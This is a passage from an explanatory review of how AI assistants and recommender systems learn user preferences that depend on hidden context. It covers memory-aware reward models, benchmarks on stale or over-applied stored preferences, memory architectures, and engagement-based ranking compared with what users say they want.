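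| Instruction for using memories | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Using memories more aggressively made answers less popular. The percentages don't apply to everyday use because the researchers chose the 15 questions per person where memories changed the answer most.

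Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They chose an answer again 74 percent of the time (34 of 46) if they had first called it "much better", and 59 percent of the time (17 of 29) if they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could explain the 15-point gap, but it is consistent with the larger kidney studies, in which people changed their minds mostly about close calls. Even strong preferences about an assistant's answers were far less stable than the clear moral judgments in those studies.

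The researchers then trained a reward model on 291 clear preferences. It scores each pair of answers on about a dozen features, such as length and whether the answer makes unjustified assumptions about the user, and learns a weight for each feature. It correctly predicted 72.8 percent of choices by people who were not in the training data. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, predicted 58.1 percent, and always picking the answer without memories would have been right 55 percent of the time. The accuracy of Skywork, an existing reward model, fell from 58.8 to 52.9 percent when it received the memories. With the memories, it favored the answer that used them in 81 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for the participants.

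The number of headings and the relative length of the answer were the two features with the most weight. Without memory features, the model still predicted 67 percent of choices, so those features added about 6 points. The model therefore learned a good deal about formatting and something about when people in general welcome personal details, but not whether a particular memory was out of date.

A reward model may be able to exceed the 72.8 percent accuracy that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as approaching 73.9 percent, the rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. Two answers from the same person can differ because either one departs from the person's usual preference, while a prediction of that preference is compared with only one answer. If every choice had the same chance of departing from the usual preference, a repeat rate of 73.9 percent would imply about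 15 percent departures, and a perfect model of usual preferences would be right about 85 percent of the time. If some choices were certain and the rest were random, with even odds, the highest possible accuracy would be 73.9 percent. The true limit is probably between these two figures.

### When nobody can name the context

All these methods need a description of the context, or at least a feature that the context affects. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a set of reward functions or policies (rules for how to act) instead of a single compromise. A candidate is *Pareto-optimal* if no other candidate satisfies all the same comparisons and at least one more. If Ruth's choices contain no mistakes, the candidate that perfectly describes her in December and the one that perfectly describes her in the rest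 of the year are both Pareto-optimal.

To find such candidates, the method starts with a random collection of them and puts the comparisons in random order. It discards every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, then every remaining one that gets the second wrong, and so on. If all the remaining candidates get a comparison wrong, the method skips that comparison. A shuffle that begins with several December choices tends to leave a candidate that rates carols highly, while another shuffle leaves one that doesn't. The method repeats this many times, makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again.

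The set of reward functions is useful only if the system can later choose the right one. In a simple simulation with two hidden contexts, the researchers chose using a few comparisons from one context, equal to 2 percent of the training data. Their method found a suitable reward function for each context, while an older method that assumes Bradley–Terry choices did so for only one. For Ruth, a few songs in early December could be enough to select the holiday candidate, as with the stored December model in the previous section.

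Distributional preference learning, which gives each option its own range of scores, can't do this because it doesn't record which high scores occur together. It may show that Ruth sometimes loves and sometimes dislikes each of two carols, but not that she loves both on the same days. On the mixed data about helpfulness and harmlessness, using the average score from the set of reward functions gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for standard training and 13.4 percent for the best cautious version of distributional preference learning.

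The guarantee holds only when choices contain no errors. A careless tap near the start of a shuffle can eliminate the candidate that describes Ruth best and keep one that fits the mistake. Later shuffles reduce the damage, but people reversed or withdrew about a quarter of even their strong preferences within three days, so errors are common. The method cannot directly distinguish a rare context from a mistake.

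### Changing the question

A developer can also keep the model as it is and change how people give their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), where people compared two short routes through a simple driving game. A person might prefer the route that collected more points or the one that showed better decisions. These standards can conflict, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A learner that assumes one standard will misinterpret the answers of people who use the other.

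The researchers taught every participant the same scoring rules, so they knew what the learned reward should be, and then tried three changes:

- Displaying each route's score on the chosen standard made people's answers fit that standard significantly better. This isn't possible in practice, because it requires already knowing the reward.
- Training people to apply a standard also worked within the same game. When they moved to a new game, the effect lasted for the points standard but not for the decision standard, which was harder to calculate.
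- Rewording the question had small effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly toward the points standard, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not produce a significant change.

The last two changes were tested on only 9 or 10 people per group. Training people to judge by points made their answers fit the assumption better but led to worse learned rewards in the original game.

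The same approach could help with context. An assistant could ask Ruth which answer she would prefer in an ordinary week, or which suits her right now, instead of just asking which she prefers. The two questions would at least give the learner separate labels for lasting and momentary preferences. The driving study didn't test this, and because of projection bias, her answer about an ordinary week would probably still lean toward her present state. Developers also risk hiding a faulty assumption if they train people to answer as though it were true.

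### Too little data for each context

Suppose Ruth asks about mortgages only in quiet weeks and about work emails only before deadlines. Even if the assistant records every deadline, it can't learn from her history how long an answer about mortgages should be when she is busy. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) tested how well models handle such missing combinations. The study used an expanded version of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which every prompt has labels for both goals, and told the model which goal applied. When each goal appeared in training with only one type of prompt, accuracy on the opposite combinations was just below 55 percent, little better than guessing.

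Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed more of the missing combinations into the training data. Giving the model a separate output for each goal also helped, as did training it to ignore clues about which goal usually goes with a prompt. But no design succeeded when the training data had none of the missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately collecting these combinations and asking people for the reasons behind their choices. Those reasons would also help when an unrecorded context affects both what people ask and which answer they prefer. For example, medical experts ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers.

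Recording more circumstances makes the shortage worse. Ten yes-or-no facts about an occasion give 1,024 combinations, so most would never occur in Ruth's hundred food orders. A model can also learn from other users' orders, but it will then learn the response those users share more easily than Ruth's own.

### A circumstance for every choice

With enough recorded facts, a learner can attribute any choice to the situation. Suppose Ruth's last ten orders include five with meat and five without, in random order, and the app stores facts about each occasion that are as random as coin tosses. The chance that a given fact matches the pattern perfectly, or is its exact opposite, is 2 in 1,024. With 100 such facts, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent, and with 1,000 it is 86 percent. The assistant might conclude that Ruth avoids meat when her phone battery is low, and miss that she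 is giving it up.

The same mistake can occur with real data. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) examined two San Francisco datasets in which people's choices seemed to depend on what other options were available. But different people had received different sets of options, and once the analysis accounted for recorded differences between people, the apparent effect of the options was no longer statistically significant. In a third dataset, of hotel bookings, the effect remained. So after giving each user a separate baseline, a developer should add a context only if it improves predictions on new occasions.

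Giving the reward model more context also means more surveillance. To interpret one vegetarian dinner, the app might store who came, what the guest eats and why, without the guest's agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* warns that predicting someone will like a personalized answer is not the same as having their consent to collect or keep the information behind it. A broad label such as "ordering for someone else" would reveal much less. It would also group more data under each context, so the model would find fewer coincidental patterns, but the assistant couldn't use it to identify which guest is vegetarian.

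## Do AI assistants with memory know which remembered preferences still apply?

Many AI assistants keep notes about their users and add some of those notes to the prompt in later conversations. Such an assistant has to make three separate decisions about Ruth. When she asks for two-line answers during a week of deadlines, it has to decide whether to store the request as a lasting preference. When she orders dinner for her vegetarian friend, it has to decide whether its note that she loves lamb, though true, applies to that meal. Two years later, when she has given up meat, it has to decide whether the note is still true.

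### Which remarks do assistants store?

Users seldom ask an assistant to store anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about volunteers who donated their chat histories. Only 4 percent were saved after a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports 4.6 percent for 7,051 memory updates.

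OpenAI's policy, as Dash and colleagues summarize it, is that ChatGPT should not store short-lived facts unless the user asks. They found that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, which is reassuring about accuracy but doesn't show that the memories were worth keeping. "Ruth wants two-line answers" would count as grounded because she said it, but it would be out of date within days. About half the memories contained psychological information, a category that includes passing emotions as well as beliefs and goals.

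Memory systems differ in how they label a one-off request. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces a storage prompt based on the one in Mem0, a widely used memory system. The prompt tells a language model to save preferences, plans and "other durable facts", and to label each memory as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other. It has no field for how long a memory should last, so the model can only save Ruth's request or leave it out.

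The labeling rule in *Jev-Mem* (2026) counts a habitual choice as a preference but not "an isolated action alone". Under this rule, one vegetarian order would not count as a preference for vegetarian food. But the published configuration saves every valid observation regardless of its label, so a later search could still retrieve Ruth's order. The rule also wouldn't exclude her preference for two-line answers, since she stated it outright.

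*VISAGENT* (2026) describes a voice assistant with separate memories for the current task, recurring choices and preferences that users say apply generally. This would work well if users made clear whether a request applied generally, but "keep it to two lines" could be a general rule or an instruction for today. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a stricter rule for what the system infers: it updates a user's profile only after evidence from several sessions. That fits the earlier calculation that one choice on each of two evenings can reveal more than a thousand choices on one evening. But several sessions in the same deadline week could still mislead the system.

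These descriptions of designs don't show how often a one-off request ends up as a lasting preference. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, lists separating durable facts from transient preferences and temporary tasks as a challenge for future work. People don't always agree on which preferences are lasting either. While building *MemBubble*, researchers had two people judge whether preferences extracted from real conversations were clear, stable and otherwise suitable for the test. The two judges agreed on 81 percent of 200 candidates. Some of the disagreement may have been about the other requirements, such as whether the preference belonged to a category with several alternatives.

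### Does a stored preference still hold?

Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to test this. They generated a six-month conversation history for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a life event changed a user's preferences, one conversation mentioned the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations could express them. A model then had to choose which of five replies best fitted the user's current preference. If the preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually matched the old preference.

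The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Scores this low were possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the history, so in many of the remaining questions a wrong reply looked best without it.

The models leaned toward old preferences. When they answered a question about a changed preference incorrectly, they chose the old preference 29.2 percent of the time on average, compared with the 25 percent expected if their errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

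Both effects are small compared with the test's overall difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 52 percent of questions correctly when the preference had changed and about 54 percent when it had not, so it missed nearly half the questions even without a change.

How strongly the old preference attracted errors depended a good deal on how the researchers set up the test:

| Version of the test | Errors that matched the old preference | Accuracy lost on changed preferences |
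|---|---|---|
| All questions | 29.2% | 2.7 points |
| Conversations written by the model o3 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| The same, with preferences stated explicitly | 49.7% | 1.8 points |
| The same, with preferences only hinted at | 58.8% | 3.6 points |
| Preference last expressed within two weeks | 47.7% | 5.7 points |
| Less strict filter for questions | 54.3% | 2.5 points |

When users only hinted at their preferences, the models chose the old preference in about 44 percent of questions about changed preferences and the current one in 25 percent. They did little better on unchanged preferences in the same conversations, answering 29 percent of those questions correctly, so the old preference affected which wrong answer the models gave much more than how often they were wrong.

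### One sentence about the change

A model could fail these questions because it overlooks the relevant conversation or because it draws the wrong conclusion from it. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues gave two newer models 200 questions with only the conversations that expressed the old preference, described the life event or expressed the new preference. This cut the typical history to about 5,300 tokens.

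| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so excess text wasn't causing the models' failures. The gains of 22 and 11 points mentioned earlier came from adding one sentence in which the user stated the change. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, which suggests the models weren't just matching words in the sentence to words in the replies.

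Even then, GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time. Some of those errors may come from the replies themselves. When the two models read a single reply without any history, they correctly named the preference behind it about 82 percent of the time.

People could usually identify the new preference from the event. The researchers gave three people the old preference, the user's side of the conversation about the event and five possible preferences, and a majority picked the intended one in 87 percent of 60 cases. But a preference had changed in all of these cases, while in the 13-week human survey large changes followed only 17.5 percent of events. An assistant that heard about a promotion and assumed that the user no longer liked Socratic discussion would usually be wrong. Some reluctance to update is therefore reasonable, but it lowers scores on HorizonBench because 59 percent of the questions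 concern preferences that changed.

Caution doesn't fully explain the result. In about two thirds of the histories, the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one. The models did no better on these histories overall, and did worse in two of the three sets of conversations, so they were failing to use evidence that a careful reader would have found.

In everyday use, an assistant could also ask whether a preference still applies, which the multiple-choice format didn't let these models do. When Ruth mentions a new job, the assistant could ask whether she still wants the same kind of answers, and her reply would supply the sentence that helped the models so much.

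Existing memory methods offered little help. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 percent with the full history, but between 40.3 and 42.8 percent with only ten messages, chosen by search or because they were recent. A conversation about becoming a chief executive may not mention discussion styles, so a search for discussion styles tends to miss it. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 percent of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9 percent with Mem0 and 19.3 percent with the full history.

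### Does a true preference apply now?

Suppose a customer at a market stall asks which coffee to buy, and the assistant remembers that this person accepts only single-origin pour-over coffee. If the customer's wristband has enough credit for the pour-over, the assistant should suggest it. If the credit covers only the self-serve urn, the customer still has the preference, but by this test's standard it should not decide the answer.

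*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request wording, and only the circumstances differ, such as who will be there, how much time there is or what the user can afford. In one version of the task, the models chose from four prepared replies, where guessing would get both situations right 12.5 percent of the time. In the other, they wrote their own answers, which another model judged.

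| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
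| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the right prepared reply in both coffee situations. When it wrote its own answer for the customer with little credit, it began "Skip the urn" and recommended getting coffee later at another shop. Lu, Wu and Zhang suggest that a model may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it before considering whether it applies. A list of prepared replies may help by showing that the model can set the preference aside.

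The coffee answer counted as a failure, but it isn't obviously bad advice for somebody who drinks only hand-poured coffee. The scores therefore depend partly on how strictly one judges such cases. Two people assessed 200 pairs and agreed 99 percent of the time about when the preference applied, but those pairs came from a revised sample, not the collection used to test the models. The researchers also left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one dish if the user is alone and another with company, though Ruth might find such an answer useful.

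The overuse itself is harder to dispute, because the models' answers seldom reflected the preference in either situation when the researchers removed the memories. Filtering memories by relevance wouldn't solve the problem, since a classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations 99.4 percent of the time. Ruth's love of lamb is relevant to any dinner order, whether or not a vegetarian is coming. Giving the models a stricter instruction, that a preference can be true without being applicable, helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra then used the preference in both answers 54 percent of the time, down from 71 percent, and its success rate rose from 17.9 to 26.8 percent.

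Instructions worked better where the boundary was easier to state. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write formal messages, for example to a tax official or a bank, for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. The models applied preferences they should have left out in 38 to 86 percent of cases, although every model could recall all the preferences correctly. An instruction to use only suitable preferences reduced this rate from 86.5 to 12.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 41.0 to 21.5 percent for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro's use of suitable preferences fell by less than 4 points. A model can follow the rule "no jokes in a letter to a tax official" without knowing anything more about the situation, whereas for Ruth's dinner it has to notice who is coming and work out what that implies.

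Preferences that depend on conditions such as weather, time or activity were also the hardest in *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a test of assistants in cars. With one memory method, Qwen3-Max scored 52.0 on these preferences and 67.8 on conflicts between preferences.

Assistants with memory can bring up personal details even when a request has little to do with the user's tastes. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users and scored how well the answers avoided irrelevant personal details, flattery and repetition. Adding a memory system lowered the scores by 26 to 61 percent. The comparison favors an assistant without memory, which cannot overuse details it doesn't have, and about half the questions test for repetition. Still, the memory systems often retrieved personal details that were irrelevant to the question.

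In one example from *MemBubble*, a user had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, and the test question asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna named four different musicians in ten attempts. With four of the five memory methods, it named Metheny all ten times, and with the fifth, nine times. Some answers had him representing France, although he is American.

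Across all questions and models, the memory methods reduced a measure of variety by 34.7 percent compared with giving the model the full history. The full history contained the same preference, but among many unrelated conversations. A memory system extracts the preference and places it beside the new question, often without the conversation that showed what the preference was about.

A low score on these tests does not necessarily mean that users would object. But when people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers to questions they had asked before, the answers that used memories most aggressively were the least popular.

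### Scoring how stable a preference is

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and concluded that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on controlling or discarding it. Some newer designs do track how long a preference has lasted or what replaced it.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, propose ChronoProfiler, which calculates a stability score from the dates on which a preference came up. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

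support = 1 − e^(−number of mentions / a)

duration = 1 − e^(−time from first to last mention / b)

recency = e^(−time since last mention / c)

The constants a, b and c set how quickly each number changes. The score is a weighted average of the three numbers, with more weight on whichever varies most among a user's preferences, and the system then rescales the score for each user. The language model receives the scores along with the preferences, as a guide to which preferences matter most.

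For illustration, let a be 5 mentions, b 365 days and c 90 days, and give the three numbers equal weight. Before rescaling, some of Ruth's preferences would score as follows:

| Preference and date | Mentions | First to last mention | Since last mention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line answers, end of the deadline week | 5 | 4 days | 0 days | .55 |
| Lamb, a month after she gives up meat | 104 | 721 days | 30 days | .86 |
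| Vegetarian food, on the same date | 4 | 21 days | 2 days | .53 |
| Holiday music, 1 July | 90 | 760 days | 182 days | .67 |
| Holiday music, 1 December | 90 | 760 days | 335 days | .63 |

The score works well for Ruth's two-line answers, which rank below her long-standing tastes even though she has just asked for them. It works much less well for her change of diet, because a preference that lasted two years keeps a high score after it ends. Ruth would have to rely on a separate step in ChronoProfiler, which can mark a new preference as an update to an old one or as a conflict with it. As with discounting, her score for holiday music is higher in July than on 1 December, because the formula does not include the time of year.

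Zhou, Yu and colleagues tested the system on photos and videos that seven people had collected over several years and annotated themselves. They compared the same profiles with and without stability scores, using three models to answer the questions:

| Type of question | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing habits and how they changed | +2.7 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
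| Predicting how the person ranked several options | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The scores improved descriptions of people, where a model judged the answers. When the correct answer was the person's own ranking, the scores made little difference or did slight harm. On the ranking questions about personalized recommendations, all three models became about 2.4 points less accurate. The researchers think the scores emphasized recurring preferences over details specific to the occasion. An assistant that gives more weight to durable preferences may therefore become worse at recognizing when one doesn't apply.

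### Recording what changed

Another approach is to store changes in preferences. *TransMem* describes a system that records the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date as a single memory. If Ruth asks for a restaurant, the assistant can then retrieve "loved lamb until March, gave up meat" instead of two contradictory notes. The system waits until it has collected several possible changes before examining them, so that one ambiguous message doesn't trigger an update.

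The system scored highest overall in every comparison with other memory methods, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. On questions about the user's latest preferences, which come closest to testing whether a stored preference still holds, it came first in only two of four settings. Its advantage was clearest when applying stored information about a user to a new scenario.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *TSUBASA*, object to memory systems that delete an old preference when a new one contradicts it. Their system keeps both in a dated note of the form "previously preferred X, but as of [Date], prefers Y". If the assistant wrongly infers a change of diet from a dinner for Ruth's friend, the note still records her liking for lamb. But if it treats her carols each December as a change of taste, it will write one note when she starts playing them and another when she stops. A reader could infer the yearly habit from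 these notes, but none of them would state it.

The best version of the system scored nearly 50 percent higher than Mem0 on a standard measure of how well answers match the correct ones, and 4.9 percent higher than Memory-R1, the strongest earlier system. Those figures are for the whole system, which also trains the language model on questions and answers about the user, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reconciling.

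Both designs depend on the assistant noticing the change. In HorizonBench, the models that took notes were told to record changed preferences, but they did worse with their notes than with the conversations themselves. A dated record of a change is useful when Ruth says she has given up meat. If she mentions only a new job, the assistant first has to infer what has changed, and a wrong inference would go into the record with a date and a reason attached.

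### Simulated users and model judges

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, which Li and colleagues needed in order to know which answers were correct. But a simulated user has one correct preference at any time, while a real person like Ruth might be undecided about meat for months. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *AlpsBench* that artificial conversations are more uniform than real ones and make personal information too explicit.

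AlpsBench uses 2,500 real conversations, and people checked the memories extracted from them. In one case, which artificial histories can easily miss, a middle-aged professional once role-played as a student. An assistant that later helps with this person's résumé should ignore the student's details. Xiao and colleagues found that even the strongest models reached a ceiling when updating memories. However, the changes were partly artificial because GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues that called for an update.

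Using another model as the judge adds a second source of error. In BenchPreS, the judge agreed with people on 88.7 percent of 300 answers, so it was wrong about one time in nine if the people were right. That hardly matters for a misuse rate of 86 percent, but it makes a rate of 12.8 percent quite uncertain. In PairPref, the model that judged the written answers had also helped check the pairs of situations, so any errors it made about when a preference applies could affect both the questions and the scores. HorizonBench uses multiple choice and so needs no judge, but PairPref found that models that do well on multiple choice often do poorly on written answers.

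The photo archives used to test ChronoProfiler are closer to real life, because the participants confirmed the answers about their own habits and choices. But there were only seven participants, and GPT-4o turned their photos and notes into the conversations given to the models.

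## What happens when online services treat momentary behavior as taste?

Video apps, social networks and music services can test a ranking on millions of real users, something researchers who study AI assistants can rarely do. But these services mostly measure *engagement*, such as clicks, likes and time spent watching, and engagement can reflect an impulse or a particular occasion as well as a lasting taste.

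Suppose Ruth opens a video app to find a recipe and is still watching celebrity gossip an hour later. She may do this every night and wish she didn't. Gossip is then not an *endorsed preference*, meaning one she approves of on reflection. She is happy with her choice to play quiet piano music at bedtime, but a music service can learn little from that about what she wants to hear on the way to work.

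### Two selves and one record of clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

Their model treats the user of an online platform as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, and if that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing that the impulsive self may keep her there too long. Three numbers describe the content:

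- The *value*, v, is the average benefit of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- The *span*, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants more.
- The *moreishness*, p, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

If W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere, the averages for a session are

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

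session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers those she watches after losing interest. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Let v be 1.5 and W be 1, and suppose Ruth wants ten cooking videos in an average session:

| Content | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Net benefit |
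|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moreishness | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Moreishness of .80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Moreishness of .83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

A session of 14 videos can therefore mean a net benefit of 7 or of 1, and the platform can't tell which from the session's length. If the platform keeps making its videos more moreish, Ruth's sessions get longer until they reach 15 videos, and then she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to maximize its users' welfare, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behavior rather than from greed.

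Some moreishness can be worth having if it comes with better content. Suppose a video's value rises from 1.5 toward 2.5 as its moreishness, p, rises from 0 toward 1. Ruth then benefits most from sessions of about 12 videos, but engagement peaks at about 24 videos, where her net benefit is zero.

Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep Ruth watching when one short video would have answered her question. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, if p never exceeds .05 and v stays within .02 of 1.5, Ruth's best session has ten videos and a net benefit of about 5, and maximizing engagement lowers that benefit by at most 0.48.

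A platform can look for signs that its content is moreish, or hard to stop consuming. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably highly valuable but also highly moreish. Other warning signs are longer sessions combined with fewer visitors, and many users leaving when the app suggests a break.

The model uses no data. It assumes that the user's tastes stay fixed, so it explains how an impulse can mislead a platform, but not how a deadline or the time of year can. It also treats what the user wants on reflection as their actual preferences, which is a value judgment.

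### Did Twitter's ranking show people what they wanted?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension, which the researchers used to collect the first ten tweets the platform's ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

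Twitter's experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. After Elon Musk bought the company, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks and also found higher engagement, as reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. But participants in the audit rated the tweets from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24).

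For political tweets, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. For tweets overall, the ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed, so the audit does not show that the ranking made users worse off. It also does not prove that impulse caused the difference, since people might read an upsetting tweet because it contains important news.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated best out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

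The participants rated each tweet once, in a single sitting, so their answers could also reflect a mood or that day's news. The audit compares a quick reaction with a more considered one, but doesn't show which would predict what the person wants next month.

In the longer experiment on X, the algorithmic feed made participants' political opinions more conservative, so a feed may partly create the tastes it later detects.

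### Ranking by survey answers

Some platforms now use survey answers in their live rankings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes showing randomly chosen users a one-question survey about how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Because only a tiny share of views produces an answer, Meta trained a small model to predict the answers from signals it already had. It then moved videos with high predicted scores up the ranking and those with low scores down.

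When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were right 48.3 percent of the time. The new model was right 63.2 percent of the time. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

The increase in engagement is consistent with the two-selves model, in which better content can raise both engagement and welfare. But survey respondents rate only the video they have just watched, so a high rating can still reflect a passing interest.

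*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a smaller test in which watch time and satisfaction reported in questionnaires also rose together. The experiment ran for seven days on 5.1 percent of a short-video platform's traffic. The paper interprets the extra watch time as a sign of sustained value, but a week is too short to show that.

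Other researchers have asked people about their values, which might last longer than reactions to single videos. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reordered posts from participants' own Twitter feeds according to a value they had rated highly in a survey. In one experiment, participants saw this feed beside the engagement feed and picked the one with more content reflecting the value. This tested whether they could recognize the difference, but didn't show which feed they would rather read.

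People may not need a feed ranked by engagement to enjoy a platform. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, in which a more diverse feed reduced the toxic content people saw without reducing their enjoyment. The experiment changed the mix of posts but did not rank them by what each person said they wanted.

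### Does coming back show lasting value?

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose inferring what people value from whether they return rather than how long they stay. They assume that a session that leaves people craving more brings them back soon but has no lasting effect, while a valuable session makes them more likely to return long afterward.

They express this with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events:

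rate of visits = μ + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂d))

Here μ is the person's basic rate of visits, the sum covers all her past visits, and d is the time since each one. Each session is expected to trigger a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through value. These effects decay at rates β₁ and β₂, with impulse fading faster.

Suppose the effect of impulse halves every day and the effect of value halves every 30 days. A week after a session, less than 1 percent of the impulse effect remains, compared with 85 percent of the value effect. If Ruth's evenings of gossip videos lead to a burst of visits only on the next day, while her evenings of cooking videos slightly raise her visits for weeks, the method attributes the gossip viewing to impulse and the cooking viewing to value. The platform can then rank videos by their estimated value alone.

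Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if the decay rates differ, the sessions cover sufficiently varied content, and the platform already knows the relevant features of each item. What a person sees at a given time also must not depend on when she visited before. An ordinary recommender violates this condition because it updates its suggestions after each visit.

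The researchers tested the method only on artificial data generated from their own model. It recovered the simulated user's tastes well when the decay rates were far apart and very poorly when they were equal. Recommending by estimated value achieved the highest value possible in the simulation, while recommending by engagement achieved about half as much when impulse and value were even slightly opposed.

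These results show that the method can work if people behave as the model assumes, but they required a lot of data. To test the effect of the decay rates, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Somebody who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A platform could pool the histories of similar users, as the paper suggests, but it would learn less about what distinguishes Ruth from the others.

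The assumption that people return to what they value can fail in both directions. Ruth might come back to the gossip every night for years, and the method would count that habit as value. The paper explicitly leaves out long-term addiction. Conversely, an excellent mortgage guide might answer all her questions, so she never needs to return.

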